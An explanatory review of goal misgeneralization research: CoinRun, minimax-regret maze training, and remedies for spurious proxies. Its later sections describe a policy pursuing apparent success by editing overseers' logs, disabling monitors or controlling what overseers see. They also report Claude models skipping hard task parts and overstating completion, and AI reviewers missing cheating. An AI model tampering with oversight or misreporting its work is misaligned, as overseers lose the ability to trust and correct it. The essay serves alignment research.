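In a computer game, a program can check without human judgment whether the player has reached the goal, and it can generate new levels on demand. Researchers have used games to study how often training must include situations that separate the intended goal from a proxy before an agent learns the intended goal.

### The moved coin in CoinRun

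*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the only reward comes from the coin.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (later retitled *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*), Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. They then tested it on new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually collecting the coin only if it was in the way.

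The agent collects the coin by accident often enough to look better than it is. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão et al., 2023) repeated the experiment, and the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels, but a policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right collected it in 55.5%. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

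Koch and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the policy had learned to move right, so the two parts of the agent had learned different proxies.

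They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the time. As this share rose, the agents less often reached the end without the coin. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented the same results online, where one commenter noted that 2% cut these failures to about a third. The commenter also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often, perhaps because they had learned that running right was not enough but lacked the skill to do anything else. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agents that no longer reached the end.

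Moving the coin a short distance during training can be enough to teach the agent to collect it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of the level also collected coins placed anywhere else.

### Distinguishing levels and regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies what happens when such levels are much rarer. Its main example is a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese".

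A level $\theta$ is one complete layout, including the walls, the cheese and the mouse's starting point. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than a chosen margin $C$ short of the best possible return on the intended goal. With the cheese in the corner, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so the level is non-distinguishing. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. Even in these levels, a mouse heading for the corner might run into the cheese on the way, so not every policy that pursues the proxy gets a lower return on the intended goal.

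The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level is the amount by which its expected return $V$ falls short of the best possible:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

In the experiments, each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 0.1%. If the cheese is ten steps away, the best return is $0.999^9 \approx 0.991$. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there earns nothing, so its regret is about 0.991. If walls enclose the cheese, the best return is zero and every policy has zero regret.

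### Why rare levels hardly affect the average

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over the training levels. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of them are distinguishing, and a policy pursues the proxy perfectly. It loses nothing on the other levels, so its average return is below the best possible by

$$(1-\alpha)\times 0 + \alpha\,\bar G = \alpha\,\bar G \le \alpha,$$

where $\bar G$ is its average regret on the distinguishing levels, which cannot exceed 1 if returns lie between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the policy loses at most 0.001 in training even if it never reaches the cheese in a distinguishing level. Training rarely finds the exact optimum. If it stops at any policy within 0.01 of the best average, this one qualifies, and it could still lose everything after deployment if all the levels there are distinguishing.

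The paper's first theorem generalizes this calculation. If training accepts any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, then one of the acceptable policies pursues the proxy wherever the two goals conflict. The theorem does not show that training will find this policy, because that depends on what the network learns most easily.

A proxy can even have an advantage if it is easier to pursue well. In this invented example, one policy pursues the corner perfectly, and the other pursues the cheese slightly clumsily:

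| Policy | Regret, non-distinguishing levels | Regret, distinguishing levels | Average regret, $\alpha$ = 0.1% | Average regret, $\alpha$ = 10% | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, clumsily | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Judged by its average, the first policy is better until distinguishing levels make up 2% of training. Minimax-regret training instead looks for

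$$\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi;\theta).$$

The share $\alpha$ does not appear in this objective. One level in which the mouse ignores reachable cheese counts as much as a thousand such levels, so the second policy is better no matter how rare they are.

The second theorem gives a guarantee about regret after deployment. A policy that can observe the whole level could in principle be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret within $\varepsilon$ of zero, regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore also on average over any mixture of levels that the agent meets after deployment. Conversely, a policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every possible mixture has a worst-case regret of at most $\varepsilon$.

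Getting within 0.01 of the best return in every level, as in the second theorem, is much harder than doing so on average, as in the first, and the second theorem doesn't provide a method for achieving it. The guarantee is also weaker if the policy cannot observe everything that matters. Two levels may look identical but require different actions, which makes some regret unavoidable. Training then gives the policy no incentive to reduce regret in other levels below that amount.

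Maximizing the worst return would not work as well as minimizing the worst regret. If the cheese is walled in, the return is zero whatever the mouse does, so the worst return stays at zero and maximizing it does not push the policy to improve in other mazes.

### Results in three mazes

The researchers built three environments on a 13-by-13 grid. In each, they mixed ordinary levels with distinguishing ones, whose share ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They also trained agents with no distinguishing levels and with nothing else. The last column gives the approximate share that ordinary training on randomly generated levels needed before agents learned the intended goal:

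| Environment | Proxy | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, each chest the agent opens earns it a reward and uses up one key. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful.

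Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy on distinguishing levels, which were too rare to affect the policy much. Sagawa and colleagues described a different cause in classifiers, which memorized the exceptions. Here, training generated new levels throughout, so the agents had no fixed set of exceptions to memorize.

The regret methods add a second process that chooses the training levels. It keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels, regularly samples new ones from the generator, estimates the current policy's regret on them and retains those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on levels from the buffer. ACCEL, a more advanced version, also makes small edits to these levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, the edits were designed not to turn ordinary levels into distinguishing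 ones.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret method learned the intended goal when 1% of the generated levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL was most robust when given the exact best return for each level, and it then remained robust in all three environments at every share above zero, even one in 100,000. Assuming 256 new levels per round, the settings for the two cheese environments imply that at this share ACCEL sampled about 1.6 million levels, of which only about 16 were distinguishing. ACCEL could then edit those few into many variants.

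Outside a small maze, the best possible return is rarely known. The researchers computed it from shortest paths and, in Keys and Chests, by comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection. Their more practical estimate of regret was

$$\hat G = \text{highest return so far in this level} - \text{current average return}.$$

If no attempt has reached the cheese, both terms are zero and so is the estimate, even though the true regret may be 0.991. The level is then likely to drop out of the buffer. This problem was worst in Keys and Chests, where an agent seldom does well by chance in a level with only three chests. With estimated regret, level selection in this environment no longer favoured distinguishing levels, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

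The methods also became less reliable as distinguishing levels grew rarer, contrary to the theorem's guarantee for ideal training. In tests with the cheese at each of 122 positions in one maze, some policies collected it at some positions but not at others. Regret-based training took about twice as long as ordinary training in the cheese environments (80 minutes per run compared with 40) because it also had to evaluate levels it did not train on.

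### Comparison with group reweighting

Group reweighting could solve the same problem if someone had marked every distinguishing level. If these levels made up 0.1% of the total, sampling equally from the two groups would draw each distinguishing level 999 times as often as each ordinary one. But marking them requires knowing that the corner is the proxy, and the sampling weights would stay the same after the agent had learned to go to the cheese.

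Regret-based training finds these levels through the policy's failures, so nobody has to label groups or name the proxy. Once the policy succeeds in a level, its regret there falls and the level loses priority. Group DRO also adapts its weights during training, but it compares the losses of whole labelled groups, so a group with unavoidable errors can keep a high weight. Regret-based training gives no weight to an unsolvable maze, because no policy could do better there.

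The method needs a correct reward in every level, including rare ones. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for reaching an empty square in one level out of 10,000. The error would barely affect ordinary training. But a mouse that went to the cheese would have high regret in that level, so a regret method would train on the level repeatedly and teach the mouse to look for the empty square. The researchers assume a reliable reward but acknowledge that rewards are often misspecified in unusual cases. Just Train Twice has a similar problem with wrong labels.

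The timing of the distinguishing levels may also matter. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then trained many of them on a second object. Agents continued to value features of the first object after the second stage. If the two objects shared a feature, agents relied on it more and learned less about the second object's new features. An agent that has already learned to go to the corner might likewise be slow to learn about the cheese. The evidence is indirect because these experiments had no distractors and the second stage did not penalize the old preference, whereas a distinguishing level gives the agent less reward for following the proxy.

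Finally, either the level generator or the edits to its levels must be able to produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. When the generator produced none, the regret methods failed unless ACCEL's edits could create them. In one variant, the edits could move the cheese to a random position, and ACCEL learned the intended goal even though the generator always put the cheese in the corner. This required making the cheese's position editable, but not identifying the corner as a proxy. The original CoinRun generator always puts the coin at the far right, so no search through its levels could find one where running right is the wrong thing to do. Swapping state factors between transitions similarly requires the factors to be separated first.

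## Proxies nobody named in advance

The researchers who trained agents in mazes and CoinRun could study "go to the corner" and "run right" because they already had those proxies in mind. In their work on tie training, Thornley and his co-authors discuss a proxy that is harder to study: apparent success, or how good the work looks to its overseers. During most of training, a policy looks most successful when it does the work well, so pursuing the proxy leads to the same actions as pursuing the intended goal. The actions differ once the policy has enough capability and freedom to do things it could not do in training, such as subverting its oversight. For example, a policy that edits the logs its overseers read may look very successful while doing nothing they wanted.

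Milder versions may already exist. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from April 2026, draws mostly on one researcher's work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It describes the models skipping the harder parts of large tasks, reporting that they have finished, and playing down the gaps. The author mainly blames reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade, and suspects that the behaviour comes from a mix of habits rewarded in training more than from a single coherent goal. He used the models on unusually difficult tasks, where he expects such behaviour to be more common.

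If poor grading is the cause, these cases are partly failures of the reward, which calls for a different remedy. Training can contain three kinds of example:

| Example | What the label rewards | Effect of giving it more weight |
|---|---|---|
| The work looks good but is bad, and the overseer notices | Good work | Weakens the proxy |
| The work looks good but is bad, and the overseer doesn't notice | Looking good | Strengthens the proxy |
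| The work looks good and is good | Both | Doesn't separate the two |

Redwood's cases seem to come mostly from the second row. If training contains only cases from the third row, the policy may still learn the proxy even though all the labels are correct.

### The argument from naming

The case against data remedies has three premises:

1. Every such remedy needs someone to identify the proxy at some point, whether in group labels, a validation set, an edit instruction or a list of features to audit.
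2. Nobody identifies a proxy that nobody has foreseen.
3. If no training example separates the proxy from the intended goal, no reweighting of those examples can separate them either.

It would follow that these remedies cannot be relied on to prevent a policy from learning an unforeseen proxy.

The third premise is close to a matter of arithmetic. Suppose one policy pursues the intended goal, another pursues the proxy, and both give the same output on every training input $x_i$. Then

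$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f_{\text{goal}}(x_i), y_i\big) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(f_{\text{proxy}}(x_i), y_i\big)$$

for any weights $w_i$. That covers deletion, where some weights are zero, and the changing weights of group DRO. The weights could still affect which of the two policies training happens to reach, since they change what is easy to learn, but the loss would give no sign of which one it was.

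Zheng and Makar, in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (2022), make the corresponding assumption explicit. To make a label $y$ independent of a shortcut $v$, they weight each example by

$$u = \frac{P(y)\,P(v)}{P(y,v)}.$$

If bad work never looks good in the training data, $P(y,v)$ is zero for that combination and there is no example to weight. Group subsampling would also fail, because the smallest group is empty. Zheng and Makar state that, without strong assumptions or additional data, no learning-based method will generalize to combinations missing from the data.

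Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, removed the exceptions to spurious correlations that they could identify from the training sets of four language benchmarks, then tested large RoBERTa and DeBERTa models only on exceptions. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.1 points when they removed examples that a model found hard throughout training, 15.8 points when they removed examples that were hard for a model shown only part of the input, and 31.8 points when they grouped similar examples and removed those with a group's rarer labels. Standard debiasing methods then brought little or no improvement. Putting a few exceptions back helped a lot, but further gains took many more.

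The first premise is easier to dispute, because several methods in this area were designed to work without domain knowledge or annotations of the spurious feature. Moya and colleagues say only that earlier remedies often need them, although *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* openly assumes that the shortcut and its possible values are known.

### Where each remedy stops

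Applied to a policy that could one day subvert its oversight, the remedies run into trouble at different steps:

| Remedy | Where it stops |
|---|---|
| Group balancing and group DRO | Labelling the groups: nobody has recorded "looks good but is bad", and the group is empty |
| Last-layer retraining | Collecting held-out data: the same source yields no exceptions |
| Just Train Twice and automatic feature reweighting | Finding errors: following the proxy produces none |
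| D3M and Patterning | Measuring the failure: no validation group or benchmark does badly because of the proxy |
| Counterfactual edits | Writing the edit: somebody has to think of tampering |
| Recombined experience | Making the swap: no recorded transition contains the new action |
| Ties | Judging quality: the judge has to recognize equally good responses that look unequal |
| Regret-based training | Building the environment: no level allows tampering, or the reward there is wrong |

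Error-based methods do not need a list of spurious features, but they do need the model to misclassify, according to the labels, examples that break the spurious correlation. Even in ordinary classification, the model can make too few errors. *UNMASK* omits Just Train Twice from its CivilComments comparison because BERT misclassifies only about 3% of the training examples, too few for the upweighting to work.

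If the overseer is fooled, the method would go wrong in the other direction. Suppose a reviewer prefers an oversold report to an honest account of incomplete work. A first model that values honesty would disagree with the reviewer's label, so Just Train Twice would treat the pair as an error and repeat it many times. Exceptions are apparently easier to find when the searcher can already name them. Redwood Research found that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating unless the instructions told them to look for it and described the type, and some missed it even then.

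Label-flipping edits help more with unnamed proxies. An engineer can plant a bug in a correct program, leave the confident summary unchanged and mark the edited version as worse. The label is reliable even if an ordinary reviewer would miss the bug, because the engineer put it there. Such pairs separate appearance from quality even if nobody has identified appearance as a proxy, and they might reduce the overselling that Redwood describes. But they don't give the policy a chance to disable a monitor. To cover that behavior, someone has to think of it and write an example in which the policy does it.

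Regret-based training could find the problem by itself if the environment included a monitor that the policy could disable and the reward counted disabling it as a failure. If the reward is instead the overseer's approval, a policy that tampers with the monitor gets full reward even on tasks that an honest policy cannot finish. The honest policy then has high regret on those tasks, and training would push it towards tampering.

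### Ties without a list of features

Tie training is the most direct challenge to the first premise, since it needs no list of spurious features. The ties also don't have to include tampering. If the policy has one general measure of how good an action will look, ordinary ties between actions that differ in appearance can reduce the weight on that measure everywhere.

An invented example shows how far this might go. Suppose a policy scores each action as its quality plus $w$ times its appearance, with $w$ starting at 0.4. Suppose also that training on a set with 30% ties reduces $w$ to about 0.13, the upper limit Moya and colleagues' formula gives when the ties vary strongly in appearance.

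| Action | Quality | Appearance | Score before ties | Score after ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 5 | 5 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Editing one log | 0 | 20 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Controlling everything the overseer sees | 0 | 100 | 40.0 | 12.8 |

Ties stop the policy from editing a log but not from taking control of the overseer's information. To prevent that too, $w$ would have to fall below about 0.053, which would take about 57% ties according to the same formula. If the tampering scored 1,000 on appearance, it would take about 94%. Ties shrink the weight by a factor, but nobody knows how large the appearance of success could become with actions that training never offered.

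The example also assumes that the policy uses the same feature in both situations. A network might instead learn several narrower cues, such as a confident summary or a long list of completed steps. Ties that vary those cues might not change how it values disabling a monitor.

Thornley and his co-authors suggest deliberately building ties that differ in apparent success, and relying on general variety to cover features nobody has thought of. Apparent success has already been named, so it is an imperfect example of an unforeseen proxy. Developers can look for it, even if they cannot yet create every situation in which it would matter. This approach would not address a proxy that developers have not listed and that the variety in their ties does not cover.

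### Searching for cues automatically

If people can't name the cue, software might. *UNMASK* does this for text classifiers in five steps:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels. It proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text.
2. The system runs these programs on the training data. It keeps patterns that accompany some label more often than chance, and checks that they do so again in a separate part of the data.
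3. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. The pattern stays on the list if the classifier predicts that label there more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
4. One language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern, and another checks that the correct label is unchanged. If the classifier's probability for the usual label drops clearly, the system concludes that the classifier relied on the pattern.
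5. The programs then sort the training data into groups for last-layer retraining or another remedy.

On MultiNLI, the search produced ten patterns, including negation and several forms of word overlap between the two sentences. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Having "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold, but this pattern affected neither model. A strong correlation in the data therefore does not prove that a model uses it, which is a good reason for the fourth step. In an audit, 94 of 100 rewrites preserved the correct label.

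On CivilComments, the patterns recovered six of the eight demographic identities without using the identity annotations, missing only "male" and "female". Last-layer retraining with the discovered groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported with hand-labelled groups. A search for single words that predict the label found only insults, and gave 68.2% even after the same statistical filtering. With a method that trains the main model alongside a model of the bias, however, the single-word search did better, with 69.3% against 66.0%.

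These are mostly rediscoveries. The experiments used BERT and RoBERTa because earlier work had already established which cues they exploit, and the training data of the language model proposing the patterns may well have included discussions of negation and word overlap. Using known cues makes it possible to check the system, but it gives little evidence of how often the system would find a cue that no researcher had described.

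The first two steps were also run on RewardBench 2, but with no reward model to test for reliance. They found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals predicted the preference. Length did so even in the Ties subset, which was built to be label-neutral. In another subset, none of 95 candidate patterns survived, which could mean that the data contain no surface cues or that this kind of program cannot express them.

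Apparent success would be hard for *UNMASK* to find for the same reason. "All tests pass" may be true of one program and false of another, so checking the words alone cannot distinguish real success from apparent success. If the proxy matched the label in every training example, the third step would have no examples to compare. An optional filter removes patterns that occur in nearly all the examples with a given label, on the assumption that they are part of what the label means, so it might discard a perfect proxy even earlier.

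Zheng and Makar instead search a table of recorded information, which for an eye scan might include the patient's age and sex and the type of camera. Their method keeps an entry if it helps predict the diagnosis beyond what the other entries show, and if the image contains information about it beyond what the diagnosis and the other entries show. A high-sugar diet might pass the first test because it raises the risk of disease, but it would fail the second if it affected the image only through the disease.

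They tested this on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and small black patches that imitate camera faults. Ten decoy entries affected the bird's label but not the image. The method found both shortcuts in all ten simulations. It first reduces the image to a network's predictions of the table entries, and without this step it found both only once.

This handles many possible shortcuts, but the right one must be among those someone recorded. For example, a developer could record both the overseer's verdict and the result of an independent audit for every task, but they would pay for the audit only if they already suspected that the two might differ.

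### Balancing every correlation

Another way to avoid naming the proxy would be to balance everything that predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this is neither achievable nor desirable. They start from a proposal to balance every word $w$, so that each label $y$ in the set $Y$ is equally likely whenever the word appears:

$$p(y \mid w) = \frac{1}{|Y|}.$$

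Four short reviews meet this condition:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

A model can fit the four phrases by learning what "not" does or by memorizing them. A model that memorized them would call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but each phrase would then have to appear equally often with both labels, leaving nothing to learn. More generally, if the longest text has $n$ words, balancing all combinations of up to $n$ words removes the whole signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove every spurious correlation and keep enough of the signal.

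Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that perfectly balanced data is desirable. Texts leave most of their context unstated, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, such as that people are usually happy to receive a gift. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would never learn these defaults. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that developers should still discourage social stereotypes, and that partial balancing can improve generalization. Their argument is therefore stronger against trying to remove every correlation than against removing a known one, like the Waterbirds background. However, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) warns that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen others.

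Their alternatives include training on more examples of negation and sarcasm, relying less on large-scale fine-tuning, and letting a model abstain or ask for more information. Reif and Schwartz later added that balancing hides the remaining biases, which makes it harder to develop models that can overcome them, so they removed exceptions from the training data in their experiments. They recommend this for evaluation and do not suggest collecting biased data on purpose.

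Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, respond that the answer depends on the feature. They consider a feature's necessity (how likely the label is to change if the feature is changed) and its sufficiency (how likely the feature is to produce the label when added to an example that lacks it). A film director's name scores low on both. The word "not" is often necessary, because removing it can reverse the meaning, but not sufficient, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

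They tested the difference on MultiNLI by training RoBERTa on one group of balanced examples and testing it on another. When the groups differed in exclamation marks, which were irrelevant, accuracy was about the same in both. When they differed in word overlap, which can matter to the meaning, models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones. Balancing had removed the correlation between overlap and the label, but the model still had to learn a different kind of reasoning for the low-overlap pairs.

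Signs of success can be either kind. A confident tone is like the exclamation marks, since adding it to a bad program does not make the program good. A passed test is more like "not", because its meaning depends on context, including whether the policy has altered the test. Training a policy to ignore test results would discard useful evidence, but training it to interpret them correctly requires examples of tampered tests.
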